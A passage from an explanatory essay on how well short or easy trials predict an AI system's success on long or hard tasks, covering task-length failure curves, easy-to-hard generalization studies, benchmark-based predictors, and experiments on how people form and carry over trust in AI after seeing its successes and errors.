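Zhao then tested the assumption directly in four experiments with plans fixed in advance. The task was a chain of small calculations. The model received a starting number and two lists, and at each step it had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Starting from 2, "times 3, plus 1" gives 7, and then "times 1, plus 2" gives 9. The answers always stayed between 0 and 9, however long the chain was.

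Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, with the same starting number and entries. Each experiment used 100 new chains and ran each chain eight times at each length. If task length didn't affect the early steps, the model would get them right equally often in both versions.

| Experiment | Model | Steps compared | Drop in success on those steps in the longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
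| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two settings | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | First 24, in tasks of 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | First 48, in tasks of 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, and 573 of 800 did when another 24 steps followed. In the replication, which used the model's recommended settings, most of the extra failures in the long task came just before its halfway point. Of the runs still correct after 18 steps, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19 to 24 in the short task, compared with 13.4% in the long one.

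The longer lists caused much of the drop in success. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked for only the first 24 answers, its success rate was almost as low as when it had to do all 48 steps. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half the drop. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the chunks of text that models read) for Qwen3-8B, which is tiny by current standards.

Success also fell faster in the second half. The success rate Zhao observed on all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than the pilot results on the first 24 would predict if the chance of failing at each step, given success so far, were constant within each task. For gpt-oss-20b on 96 steps, the observed rate was 13 points lower than predicted.

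The experiments tested two small open models on artificial sums without tools, so the sizes of the drops don't carry over to contracts or to leading models. But they do show that the assumption can't be treated as harmless. A 40-page contract might be harder than 20 two-page contracts, even if every page is as simple as before, because the system has to find each clause among more text. Even when Zhao wrote out every sum separately, so that no answer depended on the one before, Qwen3-8B did 3.6 points worse on the first 24 sums when there were 48.

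### From five minutes to eight hours

Suppose a user knows that a model succeeds on 99% of five-minute tasks and wants to give it a task that takes a person eight hours, which is 96 times as long. Three curves that all pass through 99% at five minutes give very different success rates at eight hours.

- **Constant hazard.** The model has to get through 96 five-minute stretches, so its chance of success is 0.99^96, or 38%.
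- **Log-logistic, slope 0.8.** The odds of failure at five minutes are 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101. They grow by a factor of 96^0.8 = 38.5, to 0.389, so the chance of success is 1 / 1.389, or 72%.
- **Weibull, shape 1.2.** The accumulated hazard at five minutes is −ln 0.99 = 0.01005. It grows by a factor of 96^1.2 = 239, to 2.40, so the chance of success is e^(−2.40), or 9%.

The estimates are just as sensitive to the starting success rate. If the model actually succeeds on 97% of five-minute tasks, the constant-hazard estimate falls from 38% to 5%.

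| Curve | 1 hour, from 99% at 5 minutes | 8 hours, from 99% at 5 minutes | 8 hours, from 97% at 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 93% | 72% | 46% |
| Constant hazard | 89% | 38% | 5% |
| Weibull, shape 1.2 | 82% | 9% | 0.1% |

You can't tell the two starting rates apart with a short trial. A model with a 99% success rate passes ten five-minute tasks in a row 90% of the time, and one with a 97% rate does so 74% of the time. By the zero-failure formula, ruling out a 97% rate takes 99 successes in a row, which even a model with a true rate of 99% achieves only 37% of the time.

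Five-minute tasks can't tell the curves apart, however many are run, because all three predict the same pass rate at that length. With one-hour tasks, it would take about 60 to distinguish a 93% pass rate from 82% with reasonable confidence. Eight-hour tasks are far more informative. Out of five, the model would pass at least two 98% of the time under the log-logistic curve, 63% of the time under a constant hazard and 7% of the time under the Weibull. But five tasks of that length would take a person a working week, which is too long for a quick spot check.

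The published evidence doesn't settle which curve to use. The log-logistic curve resembles METR's results most closely, since a slope of 0.8 makes the 50% horizon 5.7 times as long as the 80% horizon, which is within the range in the 2025 paper. But METR's tasks vary a lot in difficulty at any given length (GPT-5's results split roughly into thirds, as the previous section described), which flattens the curve. If a firm's contracts all follow one template, they vary less, so the AI's success rate could fall more steeply, as under the Weibull curve. Extrapolating from five-minute tasks to an eight-hour one also assumes that they differ only in length, which is rarely true of real work.

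### Whether agents repair their mistakes

A good objection to these pessimistic estimates is that the constant-hazard model treats the first mistake as fatal. People fix most of their mistakes, and an agent can do the same when it runs its code, sees an error message and tries something else. Under a constant hazard, catching half of the otherwise fatal mistakes would raise the eight-hour success rate from 38% to 62%, and catching nine in ten would raise it to 91%.

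However, the 99% rate on five-minute tasks already includes the effect of any repairs the model makes. Repair only improves on the constant-hazard prediction if the model catches a larger share of its mistakes in long tasks than in short ones. That could happen because mistakes in a long task have more time to cause visible problems, but the model also has more time to build on them before anyone notices.

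METR has some direct evidence that agents have become better at adapting to their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 failed in 12 of its runs by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 in only two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The comparison is small, and o1's failures came from harder tasks, but it supports the claim that newer agents adapt more. Kwa and colleagues list the ability to adapt among the main reasons horizons have grown.

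If repair worked better the longer a task went on, the hazard should fall during the task. Ord's revision seemed to show this, but Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve. The comparison with people has a similar weakness. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but people were still above 20%. Ord suggested in 2025 that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the figures might mix people of different ability.

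Zhao's chains are more direct evidence for one kind of work. Both models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which gave them room to recheck their sums, but they still failed more often in the second half. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct halfway number, the error rate fell back to about that of a short task. Someone had to know that number, so the result supports having an outside check partway through but is little evidence of whether the model can do the checking itself.

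Sums in a prompt are a hard test of whether a model can correct its own mistakes, because it gets no signal when a sum is wrong. Agents that write software get error messages and failing tests, so self-correction probably helps them much more. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled where there was no clear feedback or where they had to search for relevant information. Reading contracts has both problems, because the system has to find details such as a notice period on page 30 and gets no error message if it leaves one out.

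## What research on easy-to-hard generalization does and does not show

Researchers have reported several times that success on easy material carries over to hard material. Their results concern three different claims, which are easy to confuse:

- A model trained on easy examples does well on hard questions.
- Models that score higher on easy tests also score higher on hard ones.
- One model's success on easy cases predicts how often that same model will succeed on hard cases.

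A spot check depends on the last claim, because the manager wants to know how often the system will miss an obligation in a long contract. Most of the published evidence is about the other two claims, which concern training a system and ranking it against others.

### Training on easy examples

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a model trained on easy examples performs on hard ones. It matters to developers because even experts struggle to write correct answers to hard examples. On some specialised physics problems, people with a doctorate or studying for one get as many as 40% wrong.

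Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on models that are now several generations old, mainly Meta's Llama 2. Their questions covered school and college science, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt or trained on 160 of them. Then they tested the model on hard questions and calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones had provided:

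gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The study compared a model's accuracy on hard questions after easy examples, hard examples or no examples. Suppose a model gets 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones. The easy examples have improved accuracy by 8 points, which is 80% of the 10-point gain from hard examples. In the study, this share was usually between 70% and 100%, but it was lower when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college questions, it fell from 74% with eighth-grade science examples to 57% with third-grade ones.

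The invented model recovers 80% of the gap but still fails 42% of the hard questions. It might fail only 5% of the easy ones, because the formula compares two ways of preparing a model and doesn't include accuracy on easy questions. When Hase and colleagues did compare easy and hard questions, accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure of difficulty they used.

They think easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, rather than teaching it new skills. If so, pasting a few short contracts into the prompt, along with the lawyer's lists, might help with long contracts almost as much as pasting in long examples would. That would be a good reason to include the short ones, but the manager still wouldn't know the failure rate on long contracts.

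Kordi and colleagues, who based their difficulty scores on the answers of thousands of models, got much less encouraging results. They sorted each of six question sets into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained each of seven fairly small models on one group at a time, tested it on the other nine, and compared its results with those from before the extra training.

Training a model on questions from one difficulty group helped most with the groups closest in difficulty. As the gap widened, the gains shrank, and some turned into losses. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but poorly on the harder half. On a set of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest group got worse at easy questions.

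Kordi and colleagues suggest several reasons for the disagreement. Sorting questions by how hard they are for humans may group together questions that are easy for models and questions that are hard for them. Using only two or three groups can also hide what happens across a wide gap in difficulty. The first explanation is probably incomplete, because Hase and colleagues also tried a measure based on models' own errors and got similar results.

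Two other differences may matter as much. Kordi and colleagues retrained the whole model in five passes through the data, which can disturb existing skills more than ten examples in a prompt would. The two teams also measured success differently. If easy and hard examples each raise accuracy by one point, the easy ones recover 100% of the gain from the hard ones, but that gain is only one point. On the school science questions that both teams used, Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training at a different level of difficulty.

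The wider literature is just as divided. Of the five earlier studies that Kordi and colleagues compare, two favour easy training data, two favour hard data, and one favours data that matches the test's difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues also warn against assuming that a model that does well on hard problems will do well on easy ones. The warning is sensible, but their training results only weakly support it. Extra training on hard questions might not improve a model's performance on easy ones because the model already gets most of those right.

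A smaller test in the same paper is more useful to someone running a spot check. The researchers tested newer models that had played no part in setting the difficulty scores, and accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group of questions to the hardest. So other models' failures are a decent guide to which questions a new model is more likely to get wrong. But the firm has no such scores for its contracts, because nobody has run thousands of models on them.

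### Better models on easy and hard tests

There is much stronger evidence that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Statisticians summarise this pattern with a general factor, a single score that accounts for much of the variation across many tests. Psychologists have found one in human test results since 1904. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which used a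 wider range of tests, found that one factor explained about half.

Some of this agreement comes from comparing very different models. A 2019 model will do worse than a 2025 model on almost anything, so including both raises the correlations. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor in such studies is often largely a stand-in for model size. Someone who knows they are using a large, recent model therefore already has much of the information the factor provides.

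The factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, though the 64% figure comes from only four models.

It also isn't clear why there is a general factor. Epoch AI suggests that models may have one underlying ability that improves all their work, or that developers may work separately on each skill customers want. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. But if there is one underlying ability, a model with good scores should also read supplier contracts well. If developers train each skill separately, it might do so only if its developer had trained it on something similar. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for separate training in a weaker pattern in the data, in which several Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at working as agents but relatively poor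 at vision and advanced mathematics.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't provide a failure rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

This is the formula from educational testing that Kordi and colleagues used, but with a slope added and applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Here are the expected scores of two models on three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 2. The models' capabilities are the published values.

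| Benchmark | GPT-4o (C = 1.77) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (D = 1) | 82% | 96% |
| Hard (D = 3) | 8% | 33% |
| Very hard (D = 4) | 1% | 6% |

GPT-5 scores highest on all three benchmarks, so the easy one predicts the order on the other two. But GPT-5's failure rate is 4% on the easy benchmark, 67% on the hard one and 94% on the very hard one. To turn a model's capability into an expected score, you need to know the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI fits a separate curve for each benchmark, using models' existing scores on it.

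The method works fairly well when there are plenty of scores. The formula explained an average of 71% of the variation (R²) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The firm has no scores for its long contracts. It could get some by running several models on long contracts that a lawyer has already read, but if its own system is one of them, the firm will have measured that system's failure rate directly, without the formula.

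### Predicting success on a single case

An average score can also hide which cases a system fails on. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so passengers can judge from the route or the weather whether to take the trip. Two others fail in no obvious pattern, so their passengers can't judge beforehand which trips to avoid.

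In the contract example, length serves the same purpose as fog. If the firm knew the failure rates, it could give the system only the short and medium contracts, which are 80% of the work, and the failure rate would be 4.4% instead of 11.5%. If it could tolerate a failure rate of only 1%, it could give the system only the short contracts, which are half the work.

Researchers use a score called AUROC to measure how well a predictor separates successes from failures. It is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen success as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1. A coin flip scores 0.5, and so does a predictor that gives every case the system's average success rate, however accurate that average is. In the contract example, length alone would score 0.85.

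For real models, researchers have built assessors, separate programs that estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly before it tries. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained simple assessors for 41 models. Each assessor learned from the text of MMLU-Pro questions and a record of which ones its model had answered correctly. The researchers held back some of the set's more than 11,000 questions for testing.

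Most of the assessors were close to chance, and the best scored about 0.7. The researchers also measured how many questions a user could hand over while keeping errors below a chosen limit. The best pairs of model and assessor did well with a limit of 20%, but the share of usable questions dropped sharply at 10% and was almost zero at limits below 5%. Results were worse on a benchmark the assessors hadn't trained on.

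These were basic assessors, meant as a baseline for other researchers to beat. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did considerably better in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by describing what each question requires. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model follows written guidelines to rate each question on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that somebody has moved might score 4 for understanding other people's beliefs and 0 for arithmetic.

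One scale, volume, accounts for the extra chances to make a mistake that come with a long contract. Getting ten easy sums right in one question is harder than getting a single sum right, even though it takes no more mathematical skill.

The researchers rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and ran 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1, on them. Then they trained a predictor for each model on the ratings and that model's results. They also tested the predictors on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of their training.

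| Questions the predictor had to judge | Average over 15 models | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The averages give more weight to the more accurate models. On new benchmarks, the score of a predictor that used only a simple numerical summary of each question's wording fell to 0.48, slightly worse than a coin flip. Nature published the ADeLe study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

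This is the best evidence here that someone can predict a model's success on unfamiliar work. But the researchers held out whole tasks and benchmarks, which contained questions of varying difficulty, so the study doesn't quite test whether results on easy cases predict results on hard ones. It also had very few questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest models still answered many of those correctly, so it couldn't show where they would start to fail consistently. It included little work by agents, and all the models are now old.

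ADeLe also gives each model an ability score on each scale. A model that scores 4 for reasoning is expected to get only half of the level 4 reasoning questions right, so a firm that needs nearly every list to be right should look for a model that scores well above the reasoning level its contracts require.

A user's own probes can't supply the data for a predictor like this. The researchers had thousands of results for each model, while the manager has ten, all of them passes. Without any failures, a predictor can't learn what failures have in common. Sharing information between models reduces the number of results needed for each new model, but a user would still depend on somebody else's data about the other models.

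A more realistic option is to use someone else's profile. If researchers had already run the firm's exact model on the ADeLe questions, the manager could have a language model rate a few long contracts and compare their demands with the profile. This wouldn't require any probes, but the method is least accurate on unfamiliar kinds of documents like these, so its prediction would be worth checking against at least a few long contracts.

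### How much an easy pass can reveal

The case for easy tests is strongest if one general ability governs most of a model's work, because a good result on one task then raises expectations for all the others. Some evidence fits this view. Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict METR's 50% time horizons. They fitted a line on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. For GPT-5, their formula gives a horizon of about three hours, close to METR's estimate of 3.6 hours.

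Capability scores drawn from many ordinary benchmarks, including very hard ones, can be a good guide to how models compare on much longer tasks, even though many of those benchmarks are made up of short questions. An easy benchmark alone is much less useful because strong models all score close to the maximum.

WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, is an easy test that barely separates o1 from its successor, o3. By the paper's formulas, o1 should get 90.7% of the puzzles right and o3 should get 92.5%, even though o3's time horizon, the length of task it can handle, should be more than twice as long (about 108 minutes versus 46). Detecting the difference in puzzle scores reliably would take roughly 3,900 puzzles per model.

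The same problem affects a single system. Suppose the formula from educational testing holds exactly, with short contracts at difficulty 0 and long ones at difficulty 5. The manager thinks the system is equally likely to be weak, with an ability of 3, or strong, with an ability of 6. The weak system would pass 95% of short contracts and 12% of long ones, while the strong one would pass 99.8% of short contracts and 73% of long ones.

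| Result of the trial | Chance that the system is strong | Chance that it passes the next long contract |
|---|---|---|
| No trial | 50% | 43% |
| Ten short contracts, all passed | 61% | 49% |
| One long contract, passed | 86% | 65% |
| One long contract, failed | 23% | 26% |
| 100 short contracts, all passed | 99% | 73% |

Ten easy passes are some evidence of ability, but a single long contract is more informative, whether the system passes or fails it. This is because the information a case provides about ability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing, which is largest when P is 50%. One case at that level provides about as much information as 25 cases that the system passes 99% of the time.

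In this example, a hundred easy passes are even better evidence than one hard pass, but the manager can turn them into a prediction of 73% only because the example states that long contracts have a difficulty of 5. If their real difficulty is 8, the same strong system passes only 12% of them. The results on the hundred short contracts would be the same in either case, just as the results on five-minute tasks fit all three success curves equally well.

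Trying three long contracts would reveal much more about their difficulty. The strong system has a 2% chance of failing all three if the difficulty is 5, and a 68% chance if it is 8.

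## What people conclude from the successes and failures they see

The calculations so far are for a manager who gives every result its proper weight. Ten flawless short contracts should raise that manager's confidence in the system on long ones only a little, and a failure should lower it by an amount that depends on what the manager already knew. Hardly anyone calculates this way. People form an impression of the system from a few answers and then decide what to give it next, so someone can run a good trial and still expect too much or too little.

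### From one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen an AI answer one question change their beliefs about how it will answer another. They call the rule people use to do this the human generalization function. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey's 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, including law, business, mathematics and reasoning puzzles.

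In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, most pairs changed nobody's belief. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would, and used it to choose most of the pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in all. (The final data therefore contain far more changes of mind than random pairs would produce.)

The changes followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could learn from the judgements. Its predictions of which pairs would change people's minds had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor based only on whether the first answer was right. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 0.46 chance that people would change their belief after a wrong answer and a 0.32 chance after a right one.

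It can be reasonable to react more to failures than to successes, because someone who expects success should learn more from a failure. Suppose a manager starts with the same belief as if they had already seen eight passes and two failures, so they expect an 80% success rate. One more pass raises that estimate to 9/11, or 82%, while a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 73%.

Difficulty also mattered in some of the examples. BERT predicted that people who see a model answer a basic question about colour correctly are unlikely to change their minds about whether it would get a complex chemistry question right, but are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong. This reasoning is sound only to the extent that the model's errors fall on the questions people find hard.

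### How a better model can do worse in use

People use these beliefs to decide which tasks to give an AI, and that can make a better model fail more often. Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. A user who recognizes the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, so it never fails. The same user concludes that the second model is good at mathematics in general and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equal numbers of each, the second model fails a third of the time, even though it is at least as good as the first on every question.

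The same thing can happen with any two models if the better one can answer everything the weaker one can but still gets at least one question wrong, and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people give the better model mostly questions it fails, and the weaker one mostly questions it can answer, the weaker one will have the higher success rate. This proves that a bad enough choice of questions can reverse the ranking, but not that people actually choose questions that badly.

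(A higher failure rate doesn't always make a model worse to have, either. With 100 questions of each kind, the second model in the example gives 100 more right answers than the first and 100 wrong ones. It is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.)

To see how real models compare, the researchers matched BERT's estimates of people's beliefs against the answers of eight models. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the belief that the model will be right, the score for a question is:

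y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The weight α sets how much wrong answers matter. It corresponds to a user who hands over a question only when their confidence is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. The researchers rescaled the average score to run from 0 to 1. Three of the eight models show the pattern.

| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
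| 50% | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The evidence for that is weaker than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, wrong answers count 99 times as much as right ones, so the score depends almost entirely on how much people, on average, would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 63% chance of answering those questions correctly and the much weaker Alpaca about 61%, a small gap for a comparison of 500 sampled pairs. The rescaling also removes most of the credit GPT-4 would get for failing less often. A safer conclusion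 is that people were no better at guessing where GPT-4 would fail than where Alpaca would.

The beliefs in this comparison are a fitted model's estimates, not the views of people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca, and all eight language models are now several generations old. However, the survey contains clear cases of misplaced confidence. In one, Llama-2 correctly tracked which positions three football players held after some swaps. People who saw a correct answer to that puzzle became more confident about a second puzzle with almost the same wording, which Llama-2 got wrong.

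### Expecting AI to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose a simple reason for such mistakes, which is that people assume whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They call this human projection. In their model, a person's estimate of how difficult a task is for the AI is:

λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (true difficulty for the AI)

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 for someone who judges the AI on its own terms to 1 for someone who treats it exactly like a person.

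To test this, they needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict their difficulty for the AI. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests and measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems. It failed about a fifth at every level of human difficulty, from problems nearly everyone could solve to those hardly anyone could.

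In one study, 911 people predicted how well ChatGPT would do on math problems and were paid small amounts for accuracy. They gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. Their predictions for a random person fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. This suggests that people only partly project human difficulty onto ChatGPT, or that they think machines are better at math in general.

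People also drew conclusions from single results as if ChatGPT were a student. The researchers showed each participant one success or failure, on either a very easy or a very hard problem, then asked again what they expected on a different hard problem. A success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by an estimated 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on a very easy problem lowered them by an estimated five points or so more than a failure on a very hard one. Neither difference was justified, because ChatGPT's results were unrelated to how hard people find the problems.

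Expecting some relationship is reasonable, since Zhou and colleagues found that success falls as questions get harder for humans, over a much wider range of questions. Projection even gives some protection to a person who tries only easy cases, because people who project don't raise their expectations much after an easy success. The greater danger for the manager with ten short contracts is expecting too much on other short contracts, or giving up on the system after one silly mistake.

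### All or nothing

Projection can also push people to give an AI every task or none. If someone fully believes that an AI has a single level of ability and finds the same things hard as people do, they will conclude from seeing it beat people at hard problems that it beats them at easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person never settles on using the AI for only one kind of task, even when that would work best.

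They tested a milder version of this over 60 rounds. In each round, participants gave a mathematics problem to either an AI or a random person and saw whether their choice solved it. People solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was people for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

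About half the participants saw an AI called Morgan with a humanlike logo, and the others saw a "black box" that the instructions described in neutral language.

| Final decision | Humanlike framing | Neutral framing |
|---|---|---|
| AI for everything | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best) | 55% | 73% |

These figures come from only 117 people. In an earlier run with 309, fewer people also gave everything to the AI under the neutral framing, but the best choice was no more common. The researchers suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems were harder, so they repeated the experiment with clearer labels. That explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the first results, so the improvement in choices needs another test.

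The mistake was also mild here. The best split between people and the AI would solve 14.4 of the final 20 problems on average, compared with 13.2 for the AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. Even with the humanlike framing, more than half of participants used the AI selectively, so most people don't project as strongly as the theorem assumes.

A field test of Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website, shows the opposite error, in which people give up on a system because its mistakes look strange. Dewey matches each question to an answer in a library that people have checked, and its usual mistake is to answer the wrong question. If someone asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one, which is useless but understandable, or it might recommend a brand of baby food.

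The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three helpful chatbot conversations followed by two useless ones. The chatbot's mistakes were understandable for one group and strange for the other, but other parents had rated both kinds as equally useless. At the end, 49% of the first group and 39% of the second chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles. Only 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used the chatbot in the next three weeks, or roughly 15 people and six people.

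Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference in trust can't reflect a difference in quality. For a firm, a strange mistake may even be less harmful than a plausible one. A clerk will immediately notice a list of obligations for the wrong supplier, but could easily miss a notice period of 30 days that should be 60.

### When the placement of errors made little difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same reaction to easy mistakes, but mostly didn't. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from written instructions. Participants saw one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

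The bidding rules made it best for people to bid what the chance was worth to them. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid 50 cents times the probability of success, so each bid implies a probability.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

People bid less when the tool made more errors, but their bids fell much less than its success rate, which dropped from 90% to 50%. The probabilities implied by the bids are rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have been cautious with their money. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference.

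The two sets of results may not conflict. In the mathematics experiment, the extra effect of an easy failure was about five percentage points, which would be worth 2.5 cents in the diagram study's bids. The diagram study is compatible with an effect of that size, because its margin of error extends to at least three cents. But it makes a large effect unlikely, at least for this kind of task.

The researchers also measured different things. On a questionnaire about how useful AI is, participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams did become significantly less positive than those who had seen errors on complex ones. Their opinion may have changed without changing what they would pay. The average bid also covers both kinds of diagram. If people who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams bid less for those and more for complex ones, the two changes could cancel out.

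Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's conclusions depend on how clearly they can see where a tool fails. Their participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, with all the errors at one end, followed by a summary. A tool that reliably fails on simple diagrams is odd but predictable, and people accept predictable limits in other tools, such as a calculator that can't hold a conversation. Parents who saw two baffling answers from Dewey had no such pattern to rely on. The researchers haven't tested this explanation, but they propose an experiment with errors that are harder to predict.

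Familiarity with AI may also affect how people react to its errors. Among people who saw five errors, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less when the errors were on easy diagrams, while those who followed the subject more closely did not. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only weak evidence that people are getting used to AI making surprising mistakes.

The number of failures people see seems to influence what they do more consistently than the difficulty of the failed tasks. Difficulty probably matters most when someone has seen only one or two failures and can't tell whether they form a pattern.

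### Carrying an impression to different work

Many firms try an AI system on one kind of work and then use it for another. An assistant might draft emails for a month before anyone gives it a contract to work on, and by then the clerk using it has already formed an opinion.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that people expect an AI that is good at one topic to be good at others. The 203 participants answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI or another person. The researchers chose AI systems that did about as well as the people on each topic.

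Participants who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by three points out of 12, and another person to beat them by 0.8. Those who got feedback noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others, but they expected its scores on different topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's. When a weak AI did badly in the first round, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating it.

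Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much people's impression of an AI assistant carries over from one task to another. A simulated assistant helped 240 people check grammar, plan a trip and answer questions about pictures, in varying order. It was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants did ten cases of each task. In each case, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the correct answer.

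For every ten points higher that people rated the assistant's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it three to four points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the first task believing the assistant was right 90% of the time would therefore start the second with an estimate 15 to 20 points higher than someone who finished believing it was right 40% of the time. People handed over more cases if they thought the assistant was accurate, and fewer if they felt confident in themselves.

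Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover from one task to another as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. A clerk who has seen the assistant write a hundred good emails has some reason to try it on contracts, but not to file its lists without reading them.

### First impressions

The order in which people see successes and failures also affects what they conclude, although only the total should matter if the system hasn't changed. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), Nourani, King and Ragan showed 111 people the same 40 pictures of insects and similar creatures, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw all the right labels first, and others saw all the wrong ones first.

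The order of right and wrong labels strongly affected participants who had studied insects at university. Those who saw the right labels first began with high trust and lowered it as mistakes appeared. Those who saw the wrong labels first began with low trust and mostly kept it, even when every later label was right. One noticed the improvement but thought the early mistakes "too scandalous" to forgive. On average, this group also estimated the system's overall accuracy to be lower.

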